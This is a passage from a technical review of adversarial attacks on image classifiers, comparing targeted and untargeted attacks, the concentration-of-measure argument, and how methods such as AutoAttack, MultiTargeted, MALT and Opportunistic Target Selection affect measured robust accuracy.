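They ran PGD with a budget too large for the projection to matter and stopped each run at its first success, so the attack approximated a minimum-norm attack. They measured each change by its mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per pixel value, which equals the squared L2 length divided by the number of values $n$. The difficulty of an attack is the MSE at which it has succeeded on 90% of the images.

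To compare targeted and untargeted attacks, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used the network that had best withstood untargeted attacks at each size. The table gives the targeted MSE divided by the untargeted MSE.

| Image set | Target label | 64 px | 128 px | 256 px | 400 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | Average | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| VegSeed | Hardest | 6.25 | 4.50 | 2.97 | 3.15 |
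| Food-30 | Average | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 |
| Food-30 | Hardest | 5.46 | 5.00 | 4.15 | 4.41 |
| ResynthDB | Average | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 |
| ResynthDB | Hardest | 6.46 | 3.41 | 3.71 | 6.48 |

These are ratios of squared distances, so the L2 ratios are their square roots. Reaching an average target requires between 1.5 and 2 times the untargeted distance, close to Carlini and Wagner's 1.9 for CIFAR-10 and well below their 3 for ImageNet. Adversarial training increases the distance much more than the choice of goal does. On Food-30, it multiplied the untargeted MSE of ResNet-50 by 23 at 64 pixels and by 33 at 400.

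The evidence that the relative gap narrows as images grow comes mainly from Food-30, where the average ratio falls with each increase in size. Food-30 is the only set on which the same kind of network, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, was the most robust at every size. On ResynthDB, the ratio is higher at the largest size than at the smallest. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute this to numerical fluctuations, because the changes at 400 pixels are so small. But the comparison also switches from MobileNet to EfficientNet to CLIP as the images grow, which alone could change the ratio.

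(They also tuned the step size for the untargeted runs and fixed it at 0.01 for the targeted ones. This could inflate the targeted costs a little, but a step of 0.01 is short beside the distances involved.)

The absolute difference in MSE falls on all three sets, but converting the Food-30 results to L2 lengths shows that whether the gap shrinks depends on the measure.

| Food-30, average target | 64 px | 128 px | 256 px | 400 px |
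|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted MSE | 0.000315 | 0.000149 | 0.000087 | 0.000057 |
| Targeted MSE | 0.00112 | 0.000472 | 0.000253 | 0.000149 |
| Untargeted L2 length | 1.97 | 2.71 | 4.12 | 5.21 |
| Targeted L2 length | 3.71 | 4.82 | 7.05 | 8.46 |

The difference in MSE falls by a factor of almost nine, while the difference in L2 length grows from 1.7 to 3.2. MSE is the better guide to how visible a change is. If an attacker enlarged a perturbation from 64 to 400 pixels wide, it would look about the same and keep its MSE, but its L2 length would grow 6.25 times. The lengths in the table grow much less, so the larger images need a fainter change.

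### The concentration argument

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also offer a theorem that predicts a vanishing gap. It relies on a property of high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure: nearly all of the volume lies close to any set that is not too small. An image with $n$ values between 0 and 1 is a point in an $n$-dimensional cube. If a set fills at least half of the cube, the points farther than $\varepsilon$ from it have a total volume of at most

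$$e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}.$$

The bound doesn't depend on $n$. It falls to 4% at a distance of 1, which is small compared with the cube's diagonal of 693 for a 400-by-400 colour image ($n=480{,}000$).

For an untargeted attack, the set to reach is everything outside the true class's region. This fills more than half of the cube unless the true class takes up half by itself, so the bound applies directly. A single target's region is usually much smaller. Suppose its volume is at least $V_0$. The proof first widens the region by a distance $\varepsilon_0$, chosen so that $e^{-\pi\varepsilon_0^2}$ is just below $V_0$. The widened region must then fill at least half of the cube. If it did not, the points outside it would fill more than half, and the original region would lie at least $\varepsilon_0$ away from all of them. Concentration would then limit the original region to a volume below $V_0$,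 which contradicts the assumption. Solving for the extra distance gives

$$\varepsilon_0\approx\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V_0)}{\pi}} .$$

From there the untargeted argument takes over, and a further distance $\varepsilon$ covers all but $e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}$ of the cube.

If 30 classes share the cube equally, $V_0=1/30$ and the extra distance is about 1.04. Because of the logarithm, this distance grows slowly as the region shrinks, and is only 2.1 for a region with a millionth of the cube's volume. Spread over 480,000 values, a change of length 1.04 has an MSE of $2.3\times10^{-6}$. For a fixed length, the MSE shrinks as $1/n$.

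The extra distance comes on top of $\varepsilon$, though, and MSE depends on the square of the total:

$$\frac{(\varepsilon+\varepsilon_0)^2}{n}=\frac{\varepsilon^2}{n}+\frac{2\varepsilon\varepsilon_0}{n}+\frac{\varepsilon_0^2}{n}.$$

If the untargeted MSE, $\gamma=\varepsilon^2/n$, stays fixed as the image grows, the middle term equals $2\varepsilon_0\sqrt{\gamma/n}$ and shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. With the Food-30 value of $\gamma$ at 400 pixels, the added MSE comes to $2.5\times10^{-5}$, about eleven times the last term alone. The theorem as stated is looser still, because its final formula doubles $\varepsilon_0$:

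$$\gamma_{\text{targeted}}=\gamma\left(1+2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V_0)}{\pi n\gamma}}\right)^2 .$$

This still tends to $\gamma$ as $n$ grows, so the conclusion about the limit holds.

The measured gaps are larger than the calculated ones. On Food-30 at 400 pixels, a target adds 3.2 to the L2 length, compared with 1.04 in the derivation and 2.08 in the looser formula. The total length exceeds its calculated value by even more. If the images were spread evenly through the cube, a distance of 1.90 (0.86 plus 1.04) would be enough for 90% of them to reach any label that occupies a thirtieth of the volume, but ResNet-50 required 8.46.

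### Why localized images undercut the theorem

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues themselves show that images are not spread evenly. They enclosed the images of each class in the smallest box aligned with the main directions in which those images vary, and wrote the volume of the box as $e^{-\lambda n}$. If $\lambda$ is positive and does not shrink as $n$ grows, the class occupies an exponentially small part of the cube, a property they call localization. The average $\lambda$ on Food-30 rose from 0.82 at 32 pixels to 2.27 at 96 pixels, and it also rose with resolution on the other two datasets.

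The theorem allows for uneven data through $U$, the highest density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube. It guarantees a targeted adversarial example with probability at least $1-Ue^{-\pi n\gamma}$. A class packed into a volume of $e^{-\lambda n}$ must have a density of at least $e^{\lambda n}$ somewhere, so the guarantee can be no better than

$$1-e^{\,n(\lambda-\pi\gamma)} .$$

This is negative, and therefore uninformative, unless $\gamma$ exceeds $\lambda/\pi$. For Food-30 at 64 pixels, where $\lambda$ averages 1.53, $\gamma$ would have to exceed 0.49. That amounts to changing every pixel value by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would destroy the picture. The measured targeted MSE was 0.00112.

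The estimates of $\lambda$ are rough. The box method needs more images than input values, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues stopped at 96 pixels and filled out each class with flipped, rotated and filtered copies of a few hundred originals (more for ResynthDB). New images might need a larger box. But at the measured MSE, the guarantee is empty if $\lambda$ exceeds 0.0035, so it would still be empty even if the estimate were hundreds of times too high.

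Localization also weakens the assumption that every label keeps a fixed share $V_0$ of the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that an accurate classifier must give each class a reasonable share. But if the real images of a class occupy almost no volume, a classifier can label all of them correctly while giving that class almost none of the cube. If $V_0$ shrank exponentially with $n$, the extra distance would grow as $\sqrt{n}$, and its MSE would no longer vanish.

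This rules out the theorem as an explanation for the measured distances. The distances themselves are unaffected, because they come from attacks on trained networks, and measuring them requires no assumption about how images fill the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, the data or the networks. These are hard to separate, even in one of their own architectures. The CLIP classifier resizes every picture to 224 by 224, so its encoder always receives the same number of values. Yet the untargeted MSE needed to fool the undefended version on Food-30 fell by a factor of 6.5 between 64 and 400 pixels.

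## Robust accuracy measured with one target and with every target

Robust accuracy depends only on whether some perturbation within the budget causes an error, regardless of which wrong label results. A tester can search for such a perturbation with one untargeted attack, by targeting a single wrong label, or by targeting every wrong label in turn. This choice can change a network's measured robust accuracy by several percentage points, and sometimes by more than ten.

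### Why untargeted and all-target attacks should agree

Since the misclassified inputs are the regions of all the wrong labels taken together, an untargeted error exists within the budget exactly when some target is within reach. The same relation holds for logits. With $x'$ ranging over the allowed region,

$$\max_{x'}\,\max_{t\neq y}\,\bigl[z_t(x')-z_y(x')\bigr]=\max_{t\neq y}\,\max_{x'}\,\bigl[z_t(x')-z_y(x')\bigr].$$

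The left side is the highest margin loss that an untargeted attack could reach. The right side is the best result from separate targeted runs, one for each wrong label. The two sides are equal because the order of the maximisations does not matter. If their value is positive, the region contains an error.

With perfect optimisers, the two attacks would therefore give the same robust accuracy on every network. If the measured values differ, at least one attack has missed some errors. Its optimiser may have stopped at a local maximum below the global one, or its loss may be highest at a correctly classified image, as can happen with cross-entropy.

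These failures always make the classifier look more robust than it is. A tester can confirm an adversarial example by running the classifier on it, but a failed attack doesn't prove that none exists. So every measured value is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for the images tested. When two attacks give different values under the same budget, the lower one is closer to the true robust accuracy.

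This equality requires the attacker to try every target. If an image has nine wrong labels and only one is reachable, a perfect attack on a random target reaches its target one time in nine. It may cause some other error along the way, but it does not optimise for that. On ImageNet, the random target is one of 999 wrong labels. A test with one target per image can therefore overstate robustness even if its optimiser never fails.

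### Adversarial Logit Pairing

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed a defence that adds a penalty to adversarial training for each training image, which grows with the squared difference between the logits of the original image and those of its attacked version. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to give both versions the same label. The penalty also teaches it that the attacked version resembles the original more than it resembles other images of that class.

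Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet with an L-infinity budget of 16/255. Their own adversarial training without the penalty reached 3.9%, and an earlier defence reached 1.5%. The 27.9% was the lowest accuracy under eight attacks of at most ten steps, each targeting either a random label or the least likely one. They chose targeted attacks because they did not consider confusing two similar dog breeds a meaningful error.

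A few months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a network that Kannan and colleagues had released. They used the same perturbation budget but allowed up to 1,000 steps.

| Test | Goal of the attack | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kannan and colleagues | Random or least-likely label | At most 10 | 27.9% |
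| Engstrom and colleagues | Random label | Up to 1,000 | 0.6% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | Any wrong label | Up to 1,000 | 0.1% |

The random-target attack reached its target on 98.6% of images. The network labelled 0.6% correctly, so the other 0.8% must have received a wrong label other than the target.

Accuracy fell by 27.3 percentage points between the original targeted test and the longer random-target attack, and removing the target lowered it by only another 0.5. The comparison is flawed, though, because Kannan and colleagues had used Inception v3, while the released network was a ResNet. Kannan and colleagues accepted the new result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the 27.9% came from unreleased models.

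Engstrom and colleagues ran a cleaner test of the number of steps, using a single network. They first ran the evaluation code that came with the defence and found that increasing the steps from 20 to 100 reduced accuracy sharply, although they do not give the figures. On the images they examined, the loss took more steps to settle than on an undefended network, and plots of the loss around test images were sometimes bumpier. The defence slowed the attack but did not stop it, and at a budget of 16/255 the defended and undefended networks both ended with an accuracy close to zero.

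Ten steps were probably too few in any case. The largest step Kannan and colleagues tried was 2/255, so ten steps could move a pixel value by at most 20/255. Each pixel's allowed range was 32/255 wide, so an attack that started near one end could not have reached the other.

The effect of the target is harder to judge. Once a long targeted attack has reduced accuracy to 0.6%, an untargeted attack can't lower it much further, so the 0.5-point difference doesn't show how much difference the target would make in a ten-step test. Neither paper reports an untargeted attack with so few steps. The case is mainly evidence that the original test stopped too early.

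Engstrom and colleagues also object to the choice of goal because a defence that resists only attacks aimed at random labels is weaker than one that resists untargeted attacks, even though targeted attacks may be more powerful in Carlini and Wagner's sense. To show that a network is robust, a tester therefore has to rule out every error, including confusion between two breeds of dog.

### One run for each wrong label

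The MultiTargeted attack of Gowal and colleagues implements the right side of the equation. For ImageNet, they limit the targets to the wrong labels with the highest logits, and better ways of ranking the labels can shorten the list further.

In their one-dimensional example, two random starts find the error 75% of the time, but in a harder version they find it only 25% of the time. Each start in the harder version has about a 13% chance of success, so even 20 starts would miss the error about 6% of the time. If only one start in 1,000 led to the error, 1,000 starts would still miss it 37% of the time. Restarts are therefore inefficient when nearly all of the region slopes toward the wrong peak.

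In 2019 Gowal and colleagues compared MultiTargeted with untargeted PGD on several adversarially trained networks, giving both attacks the same total number of gradient steps. For each CIFAR-10 image, for example, untargeted PGD had 180 starts and MultiTargeted had 20 for each of the nine incorrect labels, with 1,000 steps from each start. They tuned the untargeted attack's settings for each network but kept MultiTargeted's fixed, which should have favoured the untargeted attack. The last column of the table counts an image as an error if any attack succeeded on it, including a third attack that combined the other two.

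| Network | Untargeted PGD | MultiTargeted | All attacks pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES (a variant of adversarial training) | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.05% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.18% |

On CIFAR-10, aiming at every label lowered measured robust accuracy by about half a percentage point, and MultiTargeted succeeded on almost every image where another attack did. In separate tests on these and two other CIFAR-10 networks, a single start per label beat hundreds of untargeted starts. On MNIST, the untargeted attack did better. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to the MNIST network being far from linear near test images. When the loss for each target has several peaks, using all the starts on a single loss can work better than dividing them among nine losses.

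The choice of attack can also change which defence looks better. Gowal and colleagues tested two ImageNet networks that were alike except that one had extra denoising layers. Their robust accuracies differed under untargeted PGD but were about equal under MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the denoising layers leave fewer wrong labels that an attack can reach. An untargeted search is weakest in that situation, so it would have overestimated the denoising network's robustness.

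*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger gap for a 106-layer network trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 and 200,000 additional images that had no human labels. With a budget of 8/255, the network's accuracy was 61.10% under untargeted PGD and 56.30% under MultiTargeted, a difference of 4.8 percentage points.

MultiTargeted took nine times as many steps as the untargeted attack in this comparison, because it used 20 starts of 200 steps for each label and the untargeted attack used 20 in total. But the extra computation doesn't explain the gap. Uesato and colleagues also ran the untargeted attack with 1,000 starts of 100 steps, which is 100,000 steps per image compared with 36,000 for MultiTargeted. It did slightly worse than it had with 20 starts of 200.

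Uesato and colleagues had other reasons to trust the higher figure. SPSA, an attack that estimates the direction of change without using gradients, left the accuracy at 64.9% and reached losses similar to those of untargeted PGD. They took this as evidence that the defence was not hiding useful gradients. They were probably right, but two untargeted searches can also give similar results because both stop at the same local maximum of the loss when a higher one exists.

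They then plotted the loss around four images on which MultiTargeted had succeeded and untargeted PGD had failed. The loss surface was fairly smooth, but in much of the allowed region the gradient led away from the misclassification. The untargeted attack fails the same way in the three-class example, where it follows a good gradient toward a class it can't reach.

### AutoAttack and the DLR loss

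AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, contains both untargeted and targeted attacks. Its main component is Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, so the tester only has to choose the number of steps. The step size starts at $2\varepsilon$. At set checkpoints, APGD halves it if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the last checkpoint left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, APGD returns to the best point it has found. Each update retains a quarter of the previous move.

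Croce and Hein also replaced the loss. Cross-entropy depends on the scale of the logits, and so does the margin loss, although less severely. Their Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR) loss removes this dependence by dividing the margin by another difference of logits:

$$\text{DLR}(x,y)=\frac{\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ is the highest logit and $z_{\pi_3}$ the third highest. Adding a constant to every logit or multiplying them all by a positive number leaves the ratio unchanged. It lies between −1 and 0 while the classifier is correct and becomes positive when the classifier makes an error.

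On 43 networks, the new loss lowered average robust accuracy more than the new step rule did. With cross-entropy, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version of PGD and 54.00% under APGD. Switching APGD's loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered it to 48.53%.

DLR doesn't remove the trap, however. In the three-class example, with an L2 budget of 0.55, the logits at the origin are 0 for the true class, −1 for A and −10 for B. While they stay in that order, the loss is

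$$\frac{-1+1.5\,x_1}{10-20\,x_2},$$

and its gradient at the origin is (0.15, −0.2). The attack therefore moves toward A and away from B. Lowering B's logit enlarges the denominator, which brings the negative ratio closer to zero. The attack ends near (0.54, −0.11), where the classifier is still correct. Dividing every logit by ten rescued the cross-entropy attack in this example, but it can't rescue DLR, because DLR ignores the scale.

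A targeted version puts the target's logit in the numerator:

$$\text{DLR}_t(x,y)=\frac{z_t-z_y}{z_{\pi_1}-\tfrac12\,(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})}.$$

The new denominator uses the average of the third and fourth logits because the original one would sometimes make the loss constant. If the true class ranked first and the target third, the numerator would be minus the original denominator, and the ratio would stay at −1 however the logits moved.

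AutoAttack runs this loss against the nine wrong labels with the highest logits on the original image. It also runs three other attacks: untargeted APGD with cross-entropy, the gradient-free Square Attack, and a targeted version of FAB, which is a minimum-norm attack that approximates the classifier as linear at each step. An image counts as an error if any of the four attacks succeeds. The nine targets cover every wrong label on CIFAR-10 but only a small share on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so the equality with an untargeted attack no longer strictly applies on those two datasets.

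Croce and Hein compared targeted and untargeted APGD on networks from recent papers to justify the use of targets. Excluding MNIST, the targeted version gave a lower robust accuracy on 35 of 36 networks. The median gap was 2.5 percentage points, and on three networks it was between 11 and 13. The untargeted attack had five random starts and the targeted attack had nine runs, so some of the gap may come from the extra runs. On Uesato and colleagues' network, one of the 36, robust accuracy was 62.03% under untargeted APGD with the DLR loss and 56.27% under the targeted version, which confirms the earlier gap with a different attack.

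Targeted FAB was stronger than untargeted FAB on 29 of the 32 CIFAR-10 networks compared, tied on two and weaker on one. The median gap was only about 0.3 points, probably because untargeted FAB already considers the boundary with every wrong class at each step, so it doesn't miss a nearby class just because its probability is low. But this requires the gradient of every logit, which takes too much computation when there are many classes. Croce and Hein therefore also had a practical reason to prefer the targeted version.

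MNIST was again the exception, as untargeted APGD was stronger on six of nine networks, targeted APGD was stronger on two, and they tied on one. Square Attack beat both on most of the networks, which suggests that the gradients were a poor guide to finding adversarial examples.

The same experiments show how much of an improvement comes from the loss and how much from the targets. The table gives robust accuracy under APGD for four CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255.

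| Network | Cross-entropy, untargeted | DLR, untargeted | DLR, nine targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | 60.17% | 62.03% | 56.27% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 46.03% | 44.28% |
| A 2019 defence, 90.0% accurate before attack | 64.42% | 48.96% | 37.29% |
| A 2020 defence, 93.5% accurate before attack | 89.48% | 0.49% | 0.00% |

On the 2020 defence, changing the loss accounts for nearly the whole drop in robust accuracy. On the 2019 defence, the loss and the targets both contribute substantially. On the other two networks, untargeted DLR finds fewer errors than untargeted cross-entropy, while targeted DLR finds more. When a paper reports a large improvement from a "targeted attack", much of the improvement may therefore come from a different loss.

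### A hybrid untargeted attack

If the gap exists because the untargeted search falls short, a better untargeted search should be able to close it. One approach is to change the loss during a run, so that the attack can still improve under one loss after stalling under another. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that PGD runs combining cross-entropy with the margin loss or with DLR were always stronger than runs with either loss alone. The average gains were 1.05 percentage points with the margin loss and 1.39 with DLR.

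Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) apply the idea to APGD in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* and compare the result with targeted attacks. Their simplest version, Variant A, computes the initial gradient with cross-entropy, then uses untargeted DLR for the main loop, and leaves the rest of APGD unchanged.

The initial gradient can matter a lot because APGD's first step is so long. Under L-infinity, a step of $2\varepsilon$ sends almost every pixel value to one end of its allowed range, so the gradient's signs determine which corner of the region the search starts from. In the three-class example with an L-infinity budget of 0.55, a cross-entropy step from the origin succeeds immediately, landing at (0.55, 0.55), where the classifier predicts B. A DLR step lands at (0.55, −0.55), where the classifier is correct and the gradient keeps the point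 in place.

The improved version, Variant A+, inserts a few steps between the cross-entropy gradient and the ordinary DLR updates:

1. At each of these steps, the attack finds the class whose logit currently ranks tenth for each image. On CIFAR-10, this is the lowest-ranked class.
2. It maximises the negative of the targeted DLR loss for that class, which moves the image away from it.
3. It records the share of images in the batch whose tenth-ranked class is the same as at the previous step. When that share first rises by more than its average change so far, the attack switches to ordinary untargeted DLR.
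4. It finds the switching point on the first batch of images and reuses it for the later batches.

So Variant A+ does use a label to guide the search, but as something to move away from. The formula suggests why this might help. While the true class ranks first, the attack is maximising

$$\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_y-\tfrac12\,(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})}.$$

Since the tenth logit lies below the average of the third and fourth, this ratio rises when $z_t$ falls, when the third and fourth logits rise, and when the true logit $z_y$ falls. The preliminary steps therefore lower the true logit and raise the third and fourth, whereas ordinary DLR would raise the runner-up instead. Al-Najjar and Jelasity treat these steps as a better starting point but don't test this explanation.

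The table gives their results on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8/255. Each untargeted attack ran once for 100 steps.

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 s |
| Untargeted, DLR | 68.23% | 276 s |
| DLR gradient first, then cross-entropy | 69.55% | 274 s |
| Variant A | 67.67% | 276 s |
| Variant A+ | 67.44% | 275 s |
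| Targeted, DLR | 67.29% | 1,938 s |

Variant A+ closes 84% of the gap between untargeted and targeted DLR in one seventh of the targeted attack's time. Cross-entropy is the weakest loss in the table on its own, but using it for the first gradient improves DLR. Starting with DLR and continuing with cross-entropy is worse than using DLR throughout.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested twelve robust networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Variant A+ was stronger than untargeted DLR on all twelve and closed 68% to 99% of the gap to the targeted attack. The targeted attack still gave a lower robust accuracy on every network, by 0.01 to 0.18 percentage points on eleven of them and by 0.70 on the SVHN network.

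On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, the targeted attack also misses some errors that the untargeted Variant A+ finds, whichever target it uses. Pooling the two attacks' results lowers robust accuracy from 67.29% to 67.25%. Because the two goals are equivalent when every target is tried, a perfect attack of either kind would have reached 67.25% or lower.

The time saved depends on the number of starts. When Al-Najjar and Jelasity gave the untargeted attacks five starts on four of the twelve networks, the targeted attack took only 1.7 to 1.9 times as long as Variant A+. The sevenfold saving applies when one untargeted run replaces a run for every target.

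These results suggest that an attacker can find most of the errors without targeting every wrong label. Targets are one way to make the search explore different parts of the allowed region, and a well-chosen starting point can achieve much of the same effect. A difference of 0.1 or 0.2 points may not justify seven times the computation when testing many networks, but it can for a final published figure, because each extra error found lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy.

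However, the hybrid hasn't been tested on the hardest cases. Across the twelve networks, the gap between untargeted and targeted DLR was at most 2.2 points, whereas Croce and Hein found gaps of 11 points or more on three defences. Al-Najjar and Jelasity also didn't test it on MNIST, where an untargeted attack with an unmodified loss often beats a targeted one.

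## How attacks choose a target class

A targeted APGD run of 100 steps takes 200 passes through the network, because each step needs a forward pass for the logits and a backward pass for the gradient. Nine runs on one ImageNet image take 1,800 passes, and one run for each of the 999 wrong labels would take about 200,000. A tester therefore has to pick a few targets before knowing which ones the attack can reach. The table lists four ways to choose them.

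| Rule | Extra work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A random wrong class | None | Most draws are out of reach when there are many classes |
| The highest wrong logit | One forward pass | Ignores how quickly each logit can change |
| The smallest estimated distance | One gradient per candidate class | Assumes that the gradients stay roughly constant |
| The class an untargeted run is approaching | A few untargeted steps | The run may be approaching a class it can't reach |

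Random targets help measure how hard it is to reach a typical label, and researchers still use them. *AGFT* (2026), which proposes a way to fine-tune models that match images with text, tests the tuned models using either random targets or the least likely class. Random targets are an inefficient way to find errors. If an attack could reach 20 of the 999 wrong labels for an ImageNet image, nine random targets would include at least one of those 20 only about 17% of the time.

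AutoAttack ranks its nine target classes by logit, and finding the incorrect class with the highest logit takes almost no computation. In the three-class example, however, that class is the wrong target, because the other incorrect class has a lower logit but a nearer boundary.

### Dividing a logit gap by a gradient norm

In 2024, Melamed and colleagues introduced MALT (Mesoscopic Almost Linearity Targeting), which ranks targets by estimated distance. If the classifier gives the original image $x$ the label $\ell$, the score of a candidate class $j$ is

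$$s_j=\frac{z_\ell(x)-z_j(x)}{\lVert\nabla z_\ell(x)-\nabla z_j(x)\rVert_2}.$$

This is the boundary distance from the three-class example, with the network's logit gradients in place of the weight vectors: the gap that class $j$ has to close, divided by how fast it closes per unit of L2 distance. (Melamed and colleagues print the gap with the opposite sign, so the formula above uses its absolute value.)

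MALT computes these gradients at the unmodified image. Each class needs its own backward pass, so scoring every class on ImageNet would take about 1,000 passes. MALT scores only the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits, then runs targeted APGD with the DLR loss against the nine with the smallest estimated distances. In two of Melamed and colleagues' examples, AutoAttack failed but MALT succeeded by targeting the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest logits. When they scored all 1,000 classes instead of 100 on one ImageNet network, robust accuracy did not change.

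DeepFool and untargeted FAB repeat the same kind of estimate at every step. MALT makes it only once, which takes less computation but relies on the network being nearly linear within the budget. If a class's logit rises steeply at the original image and then flattens out, MALT will underestimate the distance and may waste one of its nine runs. Curvature doesn't always change the ranking, though. If the steepness changed by the same factor for every class, the estimated distances would all be wrong but still in the right order.

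To check this assumption, Melamed and colleagues measured how much the gradient changed as they moved away from test images. It hardly changed along random directions. It changed more along the gradient, because small deviations added up, but the average change was nearly the same on CIFAR-100 as on ImageNet, whose images have 49 times as many values.

On the image where MALT succeeded by targeting the 52nd class, the logits followed a less straight path than on other images. Melamed and colleagues conjecture that this is because the image is hard to attack. If so, the estimate is least reliable on the images where the choice of target matters most. Their proof of near-linearity doesn't resolve this, because it covers two-layer networks with only two classes, where there is no choice of target.

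The formula also estimates an L2 distance, while the budgets in the experiments are in L-infinity. For an L-infinity distance, the denominator should be the L1 norm of the gradient difference, which is the sum of the absolute values of its components. On a CIFAR-sized image, a gradient difference of L2 length 1 has an L1 norm of 1 if it is concentrated in a single pixel value and about 55 if it is spread evenly over all 3,072 values. Two classes with the same estimated L2 distance can therefore have very different L-infinity distances.

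### What MALT gains over AutoAttack

The table gives robust accuracy for five ImageNet networks built to resist attacks, with a budget of 4/255 and 5,000 test images.

| Network | Accuracy before attack | AutoAttack | MALT | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 79.18% | 59.90% | 59.84% | 5.2× |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.20% | 58.88% | 58.82% | 5.2× |
| ConvNeXt-L+ | 77.02% | 57.96% | 57.94% | 4.9× |
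| Swin-B | 76.22% | 56.56% | 56.54% | 5.0× |
| ConvNeXt-B+ | 76.00% | 56.52% | 56.48% | 5.0× |

MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did, plus one to three more per network. On four CIFAR-100 networks with a perturbation limit of 8/255, it succeeded on up to seven more images out of 10,000 than AutoAttack and ran 3.4 to 3.9 times as fast.

MALT is faster than AutoAttack mostly because it runs fewer attacks. On an image that withstands every attack, AutoAttack makes 9,727 passes: 5,000 for Square Attack, 2,727 for targeted FAB, 1,800 for targeted APGD and 200 for untargeted APGD. MALT makes 1,900, including 100 to rank the classes. Running only AutoAttack's targeted APGD, with AutoAttack's own choice of targets, would take 1,800.

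Melamed and colleagues ran that version, which needs less compute, on Swin-L, and it left robust accuracy at 59.94%. MALT's targets lowered this to 59.84%, or about five more errors in 5,000 images. That was enough to beat the full AutoAttack without running its other three attacks. The choice of attack and loss mattered more than the choice of targets. With MALT's targets, APGD with cross-entropy left robust accuracy at 60.52%, and targeted FAB left it at 60.64%.

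MALT's successful targets also tended to rank higher in its list than AutoAttack's did in the ranking by logits. A better ranking should therefore help most when a tester can make only one or two runs per image.

No independent test of MALT seems to have appeared since 2024, so the evidence is limited to nine robust networks. It may not be safe to rely on MALT alone for other networks, because it includes no gradient-free attack, and Square Attack, which is gradient-free, beat APGD on most of Croce and Hein's MNIST networks.

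### Class drift and the switch to a target

*Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026) uses the beginning of an untargeted run to choose the target class. Its attacks use the classifier's scores, not its gradients, so the results apply to PGD only indirectly.

They want to prevent what they call class drift. An attack that only lowers the true label's probability has no control over where that probability goes. On ImageNet it can spread over many of the 999 wrong labels, or favour one class for a while and then another, without any class overtaking the true one. Opportunistic Target Selection (OTS) changes the goal partway through:

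1. The attack runs untargeted for a few iterations.
2. It picks the wrong class that currently has the highest probability.
3. For the rest of the run it raises that class's probability, and it stops as soon as the image receives any wrong label.

The timing of the switch hardly matters. Tariolle and Yger found no statistically significant difference between switching after 5 iterations and switching after 500. In their main experiments, the attack switched once the same class had remained the top wrong class for a set number of consecutive accepted steps.

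The experiments add OTS to SimBA, Square Attack and Bandits. SimBA tries adding or subtracting one wave pattern at a time and keeps the change if it lowers the true label's probability. Square Attack changes random square patches, and here it uses cross-entropy instead of its usual margin loss. Bandits uses queries to estimate a gradient. The table gives success rates on 100 images against a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, using an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The "oracle" target is the class that an untargeted run with the same random seed reaches, which a real attacker could not know in advance.

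| Attack | Untargeted | OTS | Oracle target | Random target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 43% | 70% | 70% | 14% |
| Square Attack, cross-entropy | 81% | 94% | 95% | 53% |
| Bandits | 25% | 24% | 25% | Not reported |

Committing to a class is therefore not enough, since SimBA does much worse with a random target than with no target. In the 2016 experiment by Kurakin and colleagues, however, a search toward the least likely label caused far more errors than an untargeted one. The results probably differ because their attack had exact gradients, while SimBA tests one pattern at a time and may run out of iterations before an improbable class can overtake the true one.

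ResNet-50 is the most favourable to OTS of the five networks in the study. On the other four, OTS raised SimBA's success rate by one to six percentage points.

To see whether the switch changes the direction of the attack, Tariolle and Yger compared SimBA's perturbations on ResNet-50 with those from an attack aimed at the oracle class. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for perturbations in the same direction and 0 for perturbations at right angles. Untargeted perturbations ended with an average similarity of 0.174, an angle of about 80 degrees. With OTS, which switched after an average of 7.3 iterations, the similarity reached 0.865, or about 30 degrees.

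Some of this agreement is expected because, after the switch, both attacks optimize the perturbation to raise the probability of a single class, often the same one. The similarity shows that the perturbation stopped drifting, but the success rates are better evidence that stopping the drift helps.

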